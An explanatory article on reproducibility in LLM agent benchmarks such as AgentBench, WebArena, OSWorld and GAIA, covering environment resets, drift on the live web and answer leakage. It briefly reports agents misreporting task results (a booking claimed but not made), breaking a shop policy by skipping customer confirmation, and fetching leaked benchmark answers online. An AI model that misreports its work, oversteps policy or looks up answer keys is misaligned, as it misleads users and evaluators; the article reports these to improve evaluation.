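# Reproducible Benchmark Environments for LLM Agents, and the Reproducibility of the Agent's Own Workflow

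## The parts of an agent benchmark run and three kinds of reproducibility

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An LLM agent is a larger system in which that text can run a command, click a button or query a database. Researchers compare agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. An agent benchmark puts the agent into working software, gives it an instruction, lets it act and then scores what it did. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) has eight environments, among them a Linux command line, a database and a card game. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum and other kinds of website. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives agents a whole desktop computer.

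A score on an agent benchmark is of little use to science if nobody else can reproduce it. Agent scores are harder to reproduce than scores on a written exam, because both the software and the agent working in it can behave differently from one run to the next.

In a question-and-answer test, the model reads a prompt and writes an answer, which the tester compares with a key. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a catalogue of benchmarks, classes such tests as non-agentic because the model makes a single pass, without tools or an environment. Agentic benchmarks assume that the model interacts repeatedly with an environment such as a file system, a shell or a browser. Some problems can be used in either kind of benchmark. For example, certain coding tests originally asked for one written solution, but their results change measurably when the system has a terminal and can run and revise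 its own code.

Unlike exam questions, agent tasks involve actions that change the environment, and later steps depend on those changes. An agent that renames a file at step three will not find it under the old name at step nine. Everything in the environment that an action can change and a later action can depend on is usually called *state*. The AI company Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that mistakes in an agent run can propagate and compound, whereas a wrong answer to one exam question doesn't change the next question. Even a task that ends in a plain answer can depend on state. For example, one of the tasks that Zhou and colleagues wrote is to find out when a user last bought shampoo, which the agent has to look up in that user's order history because general knowledge doesn't help.

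### One task from reset to score

Liu and colleagues' prompt for their Linux tasks includes a small worked example with nearly all the parts of an agent benchmark run. The example task is to count the files in `/etc`, the Linux configuration directory.

Before the agent acts, the benchmark's software creates a fresh container, an isolated Linux system, from a stored image and runs any script the task needs to set up users or files. This *reset* returns the *environment*, the software world that the agent acts on, to a defined starting state. Here the environment is the container with its files and shell.

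The instruction now goes to the model, and the model's first reply contains a command that lists the directory. The model only turns input into output, so it cannot run the command itself. Software around it has to extract the command from the reply, pass it to the shell and put the result into the next prompt. The listing is too long and comes back cut short. The model's second reply contains a command that counts the lines of the listing instead of printing them, and the shell returns 220. The third reply submits 220 as the answer.

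That sequence of observations and actions is the *trajectory*. Anthropic also calls it a transcript or trace, and includes the model's reasoning if it was recorded.

The last part is the *evaluator*, the program, reference answer or judging model that turns a finished run into a score. For the Linux tasks, it is a chain of checking scripts. Each script receives the agent's answer and the outputs of the earlier scripts, and the run passes only if every script reports success. An agent that has not finished after eight rounds, the default limit, fails.

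Counting files doesn't change the container. For other tasks in the same set, the agent has no answer to submit, and the scripts inspect the system itself. In one, the agent must make the files in a directory read-only, except for the user's own. Inspecting the system matters because an agent can misreport the state of the environment. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that reports a flight as booked. The evaluation should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

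A matching final state doesn't show that the agent followed the rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service with simulated customers. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle. The agent gets the point only if the shop's final database matches the only one that the shop's policy and the customer's wishes allow, and the agent's messages contain certain required figures. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could earn that point even if it issued the return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database the same.

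The software that extracted the command and built the next prompt is the *harness*, which many papers call a scaffold. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, describe it as a control layer that assembles prompts, manages tools and memory, and controls whether to continue or stop. (An "evaluation harness" is the separate infrastructure that runs and grades the tests.) An *agent* is a model together with its harness, and a benchmark score measures the two together. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, point out that the harness largely determines how past steps are formatted, which are kept, and which are brought back later. The model can use only the past steps that the harness includes in the prompt. In the file-counting run, the model could react to the shortened listing only because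 the harness had put it into the next prompt.

### The same loop in symbols

AgentBench and OSWorld both formally describe a benchmark run as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). OSWorld's version has five parts.

| Symbol | In words | On the OSWorld desktop |
|---|---|---|
| S, state space | every condition the environment can be in | files, open programs and settings of the machine |
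| A, action space | everything the agent may do | mouse and keyboard commands, plus special actions for waiting, finishing and declaring a task impossible |
| O, observation space | everything the agent may receive | the instruction, a screenshot, a structured text description of the screen |
| T, transition function | the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action | the operating system and its applications |
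| R, reward function | the rule that gives the score | a script written for the task, which returns a number from 0 to 1 |

At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and produces an action *a*ₜ. The environment moves from state *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁ = T(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) and returns a new observation. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the original OSWorld experiments. At the last step the reward is 1 for success, a fraction for partial success and 0 otherwise. An agent that correctly declares a task impossible also earns a reward.

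The notation varies slightly between papers. Liu and colleagues add a sixth part, U, for the set of task instructions, whereas OSWorld includes the instruction in the observations. Zhou and colleagues define the environment by states, actions, observations and transitions, and add a reward that can depend on the whole sequence of actions and states.

"Partially observable" means that the agent gets only observations of the state, never the state itself. For example, it gets a screenshot but not the contents of the disk. In τ-bench, the agent can learn about the hidden database only through the shop's tools.

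"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. This makes resets useful, because once the state is fully restored, earlier events don't affect what happens next. Zhou and colleagues add that their transition function is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. The database in τ-bench also responds deterministically, but the simulated customer is a language model whose replies vary.

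None of the five symbols stands for the agent. It enters from outside as a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action, and the policy does depend on history. In the formulation that Zhou and colleagues give, the agent acts on the instruction, the current observation and all its earlier actions and observations. Something has to carry that history from step to step, and it is not part of S. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, makes this visible by writing two updates for every step. In slightly simplified form:

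- environment at *t*+1 = the result of executing the action on the environment at *t*
- memory at *t*+1 = an update of the memory at *t* with the observation, the action and the new environment

Resetting a benchmark sets only the state at the start of a run. After that, the harness manages what the agent's memory contains and how it changes, and this information can be lost when the run ends unless someone saves it.

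*STAGE-Claw* (2026), a framework for generating benchmarks automatically, separates the parts of a run most clearly. Each task has a prompt, an initial environment, a target final state, a scoring rubric and a program that verifies the result. At the start, the agent sees only the prompt and the initial environment. The rest is withheld for the evaluation so that the answer cannot leak. A run succeeds if it ends in one of a set of acceptable states, where the required changes are present and everything that should have stayed the same is unchanged.

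The benchmark supplies the instruction, the starting state, the software that responds to actions, the range of permitted actions and observations, and the evaluator. The agent's developer supplies the model and the harness. In practice, this division is blurred. AgentBench comes with its own prompts, including the file-counting example, and WebArena lets the tester choose whether the agent reads a page as raw code, a screenshot or a condensed outline. Zhu and colleagues observe that benchmarks typically come with custom-built layers around the model, so a good part of the "agent" can come from the benchmark.

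### Three kinds of reproducibility

When someone calls an agent benchmark reproducible, they may mean one of several things.

*Environment reproducibility* means that everyone gets the same starting state, the same responses to actions and the same scoring rule every time. In the symbols above, the initial state *s*₀, T, O and R all stay fixed. This property does not depend on the agent, so an environment can have it before anyone has run an agent in it.

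*Run reproducibility* means that running the same agent again on the same task gives the same trajectory, or at least the same result. These are very different requirements, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures them separately. Outcome consistency is whether the agent keeps succeeding, or keeps failing, when it repeats a task. Trajectory consistency is whether it takes a similar path, judged by how often it uses each kind of action and in what order. A fixed environment guarantees neither, since models normally generate text partly at random. In τ-bench, the task prompt and the database's behaviour stay the same across attempts, and Yao and colleagues rely only on random sampling of the agent's and the simulated customer's messages to make the attempts differ.

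*Workflow reproducibility* means that the agent's intermediate steps, and what each one depended on, are recorded well enough for someone to restore those steps or redo only some of them. According to Rosen and Rosen, the system should be able to reproduce a single step, restore its exact intermediate state, and identify which later work is out of date when an earlier result changes. A trajectory alone is not quite enough, because it gives the order of events but does not show whether step nine, for example, used the result of step two.

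A run can have one of these properties without the others. For example, an agent on the live web might leave a complete record of its work even though nobody can reset the sites it visited. A harness that records nothing might still return the same answer every time if the randomness is turned down.

Large scientific computations raise a similar problem. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of systems in which AI models steer such computations, notes that strict replay of an adaptive workflow may be impossible, or scientifically undesirable, when models and sampling are random. It suggests defining reproducibility at one of several levels: exact replay, equivalent control decisions, statistically equivalent outcomes, or a reproducible reconstruction of the evidence that justified each decision. The first three are grades of run reproducibility, from strict to loose.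 The fourth is much closer to workflow reproducibility, because someone can establish why the original run took its decisions even if a second run does not resemble it.

### Two runs that both pass

In an invented example, the environment is a virtual desktop computer, and every run begins from the same snapshot, a stored copy of the machine's complete state. The desktop holds a folder with three March invoices from one supplier, for $1,200, $1,450 and $1,660, and a budget spreadsheet that already includes February's total for that supplier, $4,310. The instruction is to enter the March total in the empty cell below February's and save the file. The evaluator opens the saved spreadsheet and passes the run if the cell contains 4,310.

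In the *checking run*, the agent opens all three invoices, adds up the amounts and enters $4,310. In the *guessing run*, it opens only the spreadsheet, assumes February's figure is a fixed monthly charge and copies it for March. March's total happens to be the same, so both runs produce identical spreadsheets and pass.

Both runs used the same snapshot, programs and check, so the environment was fully reproducible. The runs reached the same result by different trajectories, so they meet only the weaker standard of run reproducibility. If the supplier later corrected the third invoice to $1,560, repeating the checking run's steps would give the right total, $4,210, but repeating the guessing run's steps would still give $4,310, which would now be wrong. The original scores did not show this difference, but the trajectories would have, because only the checking run opened the invoices.

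Updating the checking run's work without starting over requires more than the trajectory. There must also be a record that the total depended on those three invoices, and the two unchanged amounts must still be in storage. Workflow reproducibility adds these requirements, and a passing score doesn't show whether a run meets them.

The guessing run is an exaggerated example, but related passes do occur. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) classed 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs on software-repair tasks as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent succeeded through a flawed process, with faults such as blind retries or missing verification.

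Rosen and Rosen wrote in May 2026 that "benchmark reproducibility is not workflow reproducibility." They argue that a benchmark may make the external environment resettable and measurable yet leave the internal structure of the agent's work implicit. Their remark covers a family of benchmarks that includes AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and GAIA, whose tasks send agents onto the open web. Both authors work for the company ThruWire, and their paper proposes its own way of recording agents' work, so their claim needs testing against other people's evidence as well as theirs. We start with the part they grant, that designers can build an environment that returns to its starting state.

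## How AgentBench, WebArena and OSWorld build and reset their environments

To start every agent from the same state, a benchmark designer has to decide where to store that state and how to restore it. Those decisions depend on how much software a task needs. Many AgentBench tasks need only something small, such as a database with a little data, which a program can rebuild for each attempt. WebArena tasks need entire websites, and OSWorld tasks need a desktop computer, often with documents already open.

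### AgentBench: eight environments behind one interface

Liu and colleagues built some of AgentBench's eight environments and adapted others from existing games and datasets. Together the eight have 1,091 test tasks.

| Environment | What the agent does | Where the state is |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | runs shell commands and reads their output | a Linux container |
| Database | runs commands in SQL, the standard database language | a MySQL database in a container |
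| Knowledge graph | calls seven query tools to answer a question | a store of facts that the agent can only read, plus the results of its earlier queries |
| Card game | commands four fish against a program's four | the game program |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange story | the conversation with the game's host |
| Household | finds and moves objects in a house described in text | a text simulator |
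| Web shopping | searches and clicks to buy a suitable product | a simulated shop with about a million products |
| Web browsing | chooses the next click or entry on a web page | none, because the pages are recordings |

Software this varied is hard to install on one computer because one environment's packages can conflict with another's. Liu and colleagues therefore put the complicated environments into images for Docker, a program that runs containers. Each image is a fixed bundle of a program and everything it needs to run.

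AgentBench's toolkit has three parts that communicate over HTTP. An agent server passes prompts to the model and returns its replies. A task server runs the environments, each in its own isolated worker process. An evaluation client carries messages between the two servers. The model can therefore run on one machine and the environments on another, and testing a new model only requires putting it behind an HTTP server.

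The client also solves a network-flow problem to choose which tests to start. A source connects to every agent, with a capacity equal to the number of free workers for that agent. Each agent connects to the task sets it still has to attempt, with a capacity equal to the number of tests left for that pair. Each task set connects to a sink, with a capacity equal to the number of free workers for that task set. The maximum flow from source to sink is the largest number of tests that can start at once.

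In the database environment, the toolkit generates an SQL script from a stored table for each task, starts MySQL in a container and uses the script to fill the database. The agent then sends one SQL statement per turn and reads the raw response. If the task is to insert or change rows, the evaluator computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, for the agent's table and compares it with a stored hash of the correctly modified table. This works only if the reset is exact, because a single row left over from an earlier attempt would change the hash, and an agent that did everything right would fail.

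Two of the games are harder to restore. In the card game, some fish have a 30% chance of avoiding any attack, and one of the two opponent programs moves at random. Restarting the game restores the opening position, but the same moves can lead to a different game unless the random numbers also repeat. In the puzzles, OpenAI's model GPT-3.5-turbo plays the host and answers the agent's questions with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". The model runs on the company's servers, so no container can restore it. Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, warn that a company may update a commercial model even when its version appears fixed.

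AgentBench's web-browsing environment has no state to restore because it uses saved pages. AgentBench adapted it from Mind2Web, a dataset for which people carried out tasks on real websites while software saved the page's code at every step. The agent gets a saved page, the instruction and the person's earlier actions. It chooses the next element from a few candidates, and the evaluator compares that choice with what the person did. The next step uses the next saved page, whatever the agent chose. The agent therefore never has to recover from a wrong click, but it loses the point if it takes a different route that would also have worked. WebArena criticises Mind2Web and similar datasets for confining agents to states that someone had already saved.

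AgentBench's "eight interactive environments" differ in how much resetting they need. The knowledge graph is a running system, but the agent only queries it, so one attempt cannot change the facts for the next. The Linux and database tasks need a reset because the agent can damage what it works on.

A 2025 version of AgentBench uses function calling, in which the model returns a structured request naming a tool and its arguments instead of a command written as text. It packages five of the eight environments in containers: the operating system, database, knowledge graph, household and web shopping tasks. It leaves out the two games that are hard to restore and the recorded web pages.

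Liu and colleagues sort the ways a run can end into five types:

- *Complete*: the agent finishes normally, whether or not its work is right.
- *Context limit exceeded*: the history grows longer than the model can read.
- *Invalid format*: the reply does not follow the prescribed format.
- *Invalid action*: the format is right, but the environment does not allow the action.
- *Task limit exceeded*: the agent uses up its turns or keeps repeating itself.

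AgentBench tested 27 models from 2023 and earlier, and how runs ended differed greatly between environments. In the puzzles, 82.5% of runs hit the task limit. In the database tasks, 53.3% ended with an invalid format, and in the household tasks, 64.1% ended with an invalid action. Models' weaknesses explain only some of this, because the environments also treat mistakes differently. A single badly formatted reply ends a database run, whereas the card game allows five attempts at a legal reply. In the household tasks, the software replaces a badly formatted reply with the most similarly worded permitted action, and no household run ended with an invalid format. The rules for ending a run are therefore part of the environment, and reproducing AgentBench requires the same retry rules as well as the same containers.

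### WebArena: whole websites in containers

A WebArena agent works in a browser. At each step it receives the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the current tab. It can click, hover, type, press key combinations, scroll, open, close and switch tabs, and go to another address. The software can number the elements of a page, so the agent can add a product to the shopping cart with a command such as `click [1582]`, without needing the button's position on the screen.

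Real websites would have been simpler to use, but Zhou and colleagues list three reasons against them: sites block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, their content changes unpredictably, and so does their configuration. Any of these could make one agent's score incomparable with that of another agent tested a month later. Zhou and colleagues instead ran their own sites on open-source software and filled them with data from real ones:

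- an online shop with about 90,000 products
- a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, with 95 communities and 127,390 posts
- a copy of GitLab, a site for developing software together, with 300 projects
- the administration pages of an online shop, where staff manage products and customers

WebArena also includes a map, a calculator, a scratchpad, user manuals and an offline copy of the English Wikipedia from May 2023. The map covers only the northeastern United States because storage was limited.

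WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, an average of about 3.3 tasks each. One template reads "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one", and the task writers filled the gaps with different pairs of sites. Tasks from the same template may need quite different work. For example, one template produced both "Fork metaseq", which takes a few clicks to make a personal copy of one software project, and a task to copy all of Facebook's projects.

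Each WebArena website has its own Docker image, which contains all of the site's code, data and content, with nothing stored in outside folders. Docker leaves the image unchanged while a container runs and keeps the agent's changes in the container. To reset a site, the tester stops and deletes its container, which removes all new posts, orders and accounts, and then starts a new one from the original image. According to Zhou and colleagues, this takes between a few seconds and a minute, depending on the site.

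The starting state includes the browser as well as the websites. Zhou and colleagues gave the agent a user account on each site. Saved cookies, small pieces of data that sites use to recognise a browser, log the agent in automatically. The shopping account has more than 35 orders over two years, and without that history the question about the user's last shampoo purchase would have no answer.

### What leaks when WebArena skips a reset

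Zhou and colleagues don't require a reset before every task, because many tasks only ask the agent to find information. They also argue that resets add little to the total time, since waiting for the model's replies takes time anyway. Still, at one minute each, 812 resets in a row would take about 13 and a half hours.

Skipping resets is safe as long as no earlier change affects a later task. In WebArena, if an agent buys shampoo, by instruction or by mistake, and nobody resets the shop, the correct answer to the question about the last shampoo purchase changes. The evaluator still uses the old reference answer, so an agent that reads the order history correctly fails. Another task asks the agent to post a question on the forum about whether a car is necessary in New York, and the evaluator looks for a post in the right community with the right words. If such a post is still there from an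 earlier attempt, an agent that only ends up on that page might pass without posting anything.

Skipping resets after read-only tasks is also a problem because an agent can change the site even when the task doesn't require it. For example, an agent looking up a printer's price can press "Add to Cart" by accident. A cautious tester would check the recorded actions to decide whether to reset, or reset after every task.

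BrowserGym, by Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, provides a common interface to six web-agent benchmarks, including WebArena, and its companion AgentLab runs the experiments. BrowserGym's function `prepare_backend()` checks the web servers' addresses and login details, then runs whatever reset the benchmark needs. This is meant to remove one agent's changes, such as a rewritten user profile description, before the next agent starts.

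Tasks within one agent's evaluation can still affect each other, so BrowserGym supplies a dependency graph, which lists the tasks that must come before others, and AgentLab follows that order. This slows evaluation because fewer tasks can run in parallel. On other benchmarks, a laptop can run up to 20 tasks at once and a large server 50 to 100, but WebArena's dependencies reduce this to between two and four.

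A fixed task order protects against conflicts that the benchmark's designers foresaw, but less so against unexpected actions, such as an agent deleting a project that a later task needs. Using fresh containers for every task would remove this risk and allow more parallel runs, but it would require more computing power and more restarts. Published WebArena scores can therefore come from runs that used the same images and tasks but differed in how clean each task's starting state was.

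### OSWorld: one snapshot plus a set of instructions

OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu and 43 on Windows. They involve ordinary programs such as Chrome, the email program Thunderbird, the image editor GIMP and the office suite LibreOffice. Of the Ubuntu tasks, 101 require more than one program. The agent controls the mouse and keyboard by writing short Python scripts.

OSWorld uses virtual machines instead of containers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, while containers share the core of the host's operating system. Virtual machines need more computing resources, but they can run Windows as well as Linux, and they protect the host computer from damage by the agent. They also support snapshots, or saved copies of the machine's state, which make resets efficient.

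Each task has a configuration file that specifies everything from the reset to the score. Consider a task in which the agent has to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of receipts. The run goes as follows:

1. The software on the host computer starts a virtual machine and restores the snapshot that the file names. The machine now has its standard programs and settings, but no receipts.
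2. The host downloads the spreadsheet and the receipts from the internet and copies them into the virtual machine.
3. Preparatory commands open the spreadsheet in LibreOffice.
4. The agent takes over and works until it stops or runs out of steps.
5. Post-processing commands bring the spreadsheet window to the front and save the file.
6. The host copies the finished spreadsheet out of the virtual machine and downloads a reference version.
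7. The evaluation function that the file names compares the two and returns a score.

People usually ask for help in the middle of something, with several windows open and a document half finished, rather than on a freshly started computer. Xie and colleagues included steps 2 and 3 so that tasks could begin at such points, and they created 302 different starting states. In some, the preparatory commands turn a presentation to its fifth page or resize a window.

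Xie and colleagues set up the 302 starting states from a shared snapshot, with a short list of files and commands for each task. Saving a separate snapshot for each state would take far more space, because a snapshot also stores a great deal of hardware state that the task doesn't need. Each would take gigabytes, and even at one gigabyte each, they would fill about 300 gigabytes. The shared snapshot also makes it easier to add tasks, since a new task needs a new configuration file but no new disk image.

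The saving makes a task's starting state harder to reproduce. A snapshot of the prepared desktop would restore the same windows in the same places every time, but a list of commands has to recreate them, and each command can fail. The download link may stop working, LibreOffice may open slowly, or a preparatory click may land before the window is ready. The agent then starts from a state that the task's designer did not intend, even though the snapshot itself was restored correctly.

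In step 5, the file is saved after the agent has stopped. A spreadsheet program keeps recent edits in memory until someone saves them, and the evaluator reads the file on disk, so an agent that forgot to save can pass only if the post-processing commands save the file. Reproducing a score therefore requires those commands as well as the snapshot and the evaluation function.

### Resets on Linux, Windows, macOS, iOS and Android

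OSWorld's main set runs only on Ubuntu, partly because of licences. Xie and colleagues avoided macOS because installing it on non-Apple computers is illegal, and users have to activate the Windows tasks themselves. The newer *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, November 2026) sets 300 tasks across Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, including 12 in which the agent uses a desktop computer and a phone together. Before each task, its software restores a clean baseline using a method that depends on the operating system.

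| System | How OS-Omni resets it |
|---|---|
| Linux | returns the virtual machine to a clean snapshot |
| Windows | restores a master copy of the virtual machine's storage |
| macOS | makes a new copy of a baseline virtual machine with the program Tart |
| iOS | makes a new copy of a simulated phone |
| Android | resets the data of the applications and the device with commands sent through ADB, Android's remote-control tool |

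The first four methods replace the old machine, or at least its storage, with a known good one, so the tester doesn't need to know what the previous agent changed. The Android method instead uses commands to reset particular data and leaves the rest of the device as it was, so the designer has to think of every place where an agent could leave something behind. The tasks that combine a desktop with a phone need both devices in the right state, because the agent moves files between them and the evaluator inspects both.

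After restoring the baseline, Shen and colleagues add the task's data and then arrange the programs on the screen, as OSWorld does. They wrote 18 applications of their own, including a shop, a bank and a travel-booking service, and 180 of the 300 tasks use at least one of them. For these tasks, the setup program resets the application's data, adds the records the task needs, opens the application and verifies the starting state before the agent takes control. This check addresses the weakness of OSWorld's command lists, because a failed setup step can stop the run before it produces a misleading score.

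The custom applications also replace services that testers could not reset. Testers cannot make a commercial shop delete an order before the next run, and a test that uses a real shop needs real accounts and payments. The imitation shop keeps its products, carts and orders in local storage, where the setup program can overwrite them and the evaluator can read them. As in WebArena, the test loses some realism because the agent uses a simplified shop whose design never changes.

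Licences limit this wider coverage. The macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware, and Windows again requires activation. Environment reproducibility includes availability to everyone, so the Ubuntu tasks are more reproducible in that respect than the macOS ones, even if both reset equally exactly.

### What a reset does not cover

Restoring a virtual machine's disk does not reset its clock, which normally follows the host's, so the files in a snapshot grow older every day. An instruction that mentions "the past few days" may fit the receipts when the designer writes the task but not a year later. Shen and colleagues set a fixed date inside their own applications where dates matter. In their bank, it is always June 1, 2026, so a transfer that is still pending in one run is pending in all of them. Other programs on the same machine do not share that date.

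Differences in computer speed can also make results harder to reproduce. WebArena's sites respond to an action the same way every time, but they take longer on a slow computer. If the software takes its screenshot too early, the agent sees a half-loaded page and may click on something else. The agent can choose to wait, but in OS-Omni each wait uses one of the permitted steps, so an agent on a slower machine may have fewer steps left for the task. Shen and colleagues found that delayed loading, unexpected dialog boxes and missing confirmation steps were common sources of failure.

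Some software that affects a run lies outside the container or virtual machine. BrowserGym, for instance, controls the browser through a program called Playwright. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues note that a different version of Playwright, or of any other package, could change how the benchmark or the agent behaves. Freezing every version would avoid this but would also keep out bug fixes and security updates. AgentLab instead records the versions of the benchmark, the packages and the operating system with each experiment, so that someone who gets a different score can look for the cause.

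AgentLab can also test whether an environment still behaves as it did. A special agent repeats the actions of an earlier run on the same tasks, without asking a model for new decisions, and the software displays the differences between the old and new prompts. Since the actions are identical, a difference in the prompts points to the environment or the software around it. The test is most useful for the first few steps, because once the two runs have diverged, later actions may no longer make sense and further differences are little help in finding the original cause.

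The largest gap is that snapshots and containers don't capture the network services a benchmark depends on. OSWorld downloads task files and reference answers from the internet, so a run needs those servers as well as the snapshot. WebArena's containers include the websites but not the OpenAI model that judges some of the free-text answers. A few OSWorld tasks ask about facts that change, such as a researcher's citation count. A stored answer would go out of date, so the evaluator looks up the current value on the live web after the agent finishes. Two agents tested a month apart can therefore face different pages and different correct answers, even if they start from the same snapshot.

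## How environments drift: GAIA, live websites and the repair of OSWorld

OSWorld keeps most of its environment inside a virtual machine and uses the live web for some tasks, while GAIA's environment is mostly the live web. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions for general AI assistants, many of which require looking things up online. The benchmark supplies the questions, the answers and, for some questions, an attached file. It doesn't supply the websites, so testers can't reset them, and the pages an agent needs can change or vanish at any time. This kind of change is usually called *drift*.

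### GAIA: fixed answers on a changing web

One of the easier GAIA questions asks how many patients enrolled in an early-2018 clinical trial on acne, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The answer is 90. The person who wrote the question took eight steps and eight minutes to find the trial, check its dates, open a tabular view of the record and read the number.

Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels by how many steps and tools the question writers needed. The 146 Level 1 questions generally take at most five steps and one tool. The 245 Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and the 75 Level 3 questions can take any number of either. These limits are loose, since the acne question counts as Level 1 despite its eight steps. One Level 3 question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify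 the one who looks smaller, find the group he trained with, and work out which member of that group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, excluding those who never flew.

Every GAIA answer is a number, a few words or a short list. The evaluator standardizes the format and checks for a near-exact match, so it needs no judging model and does not check how the agent found the answer. In the notation of the first section, GAIA fixes the reward function R, while the owners of the websites control the transitions T and much of what the agent observes.

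GAIA needs resetting less than WebArena does. Its questions require no action on a website beyond clicking, so agents don't have to post, buy or book anything, and they leave little behind for the next agent to find. But testers can't restore the web to how it was when the questions were written.

To help their questions last, Mialon and colleagues told the question writers to avoid answers that could change with time and to rely on sources unlikely to disappear, such as Wikipedia. Some questions also name a date. One asks how the butterfat in a pint of ice cream compares with the US federal standard "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020". Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, so an agent can still find the right one if it opens the page's history. Two new people then answered each draft question independently. Of 623 drafts, 68% were good as they stood, and Mialon and colleagues corrected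 or removed the rest.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reprints a GAIA question that specifies no date. It asks how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon, using the minimum distance on the Moon's Wikipedia page. The answer is rounded to the nearest thousand hours, so correcting the distance by a few kilometres would make no difference. The paper used 27 GAIA questions to study uncertainty in test scores because an agent that searches the live web may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next.

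Agents can lose access to an answer even if the answer doesn't change. The acne trial is over, so its enrolment will stay at 90. But if the website dropped the tabular view or began to block automated visitors, the same agent that passed last year could fail today. Mialon and colleagues checked that each site's `robots.txt` file, where owners state which pages automated visitors may open, allowed access to the evidence, but owners can change that file at any time.

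An agent's tools can also disappear. In one of the runs that Mialon and colleagues published, GPT-4 used OpenAI's browsing tool to find the colours of a parachute in the film *Goldfinger*. OpenAI then withdrew that version, and the run could not be repeated with its replacement. Mialon and colleagues also expected the benchmark itself to decay, either because information vanished from the web or because the answers got into training data. They suggested removing broken questions and adding new ones every year.

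### When the answers leak

Vanished pages make GAIA questions harder, but the release of some answers makes those questions easier. Mialon and colleagues released the answers to 166 questions for developers to practise on and withheld the answers to the other 300 for a public leaderboard. The 166 are usually called the validation set, though later studies count 165 questions in it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) notes that an agent with web search could find the validation answers online. It also describes a less obvious leak. A search for text shared with benchmarks flagged four messages, which matched two GAIA questions and one from another benchmark. All four came from sessions in which someone had typed in benchmark questions while testing a company's product.

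Some testers try to stop agents from looking up the answers. *MCP-Flow* (2025) removed the words "GAIA" and "HuggingFace" from its agents' searches, since Hugging Face hosts the dataset. An agent can still find a copy by searching for a distinctive phrase from the question.

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such lookups matter on BrowseComp, another benchmark of questions about hard-to-find facts online. It counted a run as leaked only if the agent made a request that targeted a benchmark site and a language model judged that the returned content closely matched the question. Across five openly available models, the share of leaked runs ranged from 2.1% to 11.2%. In the worst case, Agents-A1, blocking the leaks cut accuracy on the affected questions from 91.6% to 46.5% and overall accuracy from 63.4% to 58.3%. Some of the drop may have other causes, because results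 vary between runs and the blocks can also hide useful pages on Hugging Face or GitHub.

Blocking websites does not stop a model from giving answers it already knows. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the BrowseComp questions without web access. Pang and colleagues attribute this to models knowing about more subjects, and they point out that a strong model may guess a candidate and use the web only to confirm it. The agent is then credited with a correct answer without doing the open-ended search the benchmark was meant to test.

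### GAIA scores since 2023

GAIA was very hard for AI systems in 2023. GPT-4 answered 9.1% of the Level 1 questions correctly, 2.6% of Level 2 and none of Level 3. With plug-ins that testers picked by hand for each question, it answered 30.3%, 9.7% and 0%, about 15% overall. The people who checked the questions got 92% right.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a top score of 64.8% on the public validation questions, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The official *GAIA Leaderboard* now lists a June 3, 2026 entry by CustomGPT.ai that scored 93.36% on the withheld questions, slightly above the human figure, and 87.76% on Level 3. But the leaderboard lists only each system's best run, while Mialon and colleagues averaged three runs where they could. Pang and colleagues report 93.1% for the openly available model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but on 103 public questions that need only text. These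 three scores come from different sets of questions, so small gaps between them mean little.

The 93% score on the withheld questions also suggests that at most roughly 7% of them have become impossible to answer. The choice of durable sources therefore seems to have worked fairly well for two and a half years. However, a model may still answer correctly from memory after the source page has disappeared, and the question then no longer tests web search.

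Meta, where several of GAIA's creators worked, has since released Gaia2, which comes with the kind of environment that GAIA lacked. According to Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, testers install the company's research environment and then run the benchmark in it.

### Why OSWorld needed repair

OSWorld drifted even though it had resettable virtual machines from the start. XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains it, spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before its release in April 2024. Fifteen months later, the lab had collected about 300 problems reported by AI companies and other users, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. About ten people worked for roughly two months to check and fix them. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), XLANG Lab's July 28 announcement of the repaired version, concludes that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than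 we imagined".

Some of the problems had been there from the start. For example, an instruction to give an image a green background didn't say which green, and some evaluators rejected correct solutions that their designers had not foreseen. The rest arose because the web changed or the benchmark ran on different machines. They had four main causes.

Websites increasingly blocked automated visitors. The car-rental site Budget.com introduced CAPTCHAs after OSWorld's release, and the basketball site NBA.com blocked visitors from certain places. Restoring the virtual machine does not help, because the block is on the website's server. Two testers with identical snapshots can get different results if their IP addresses are in different countries.

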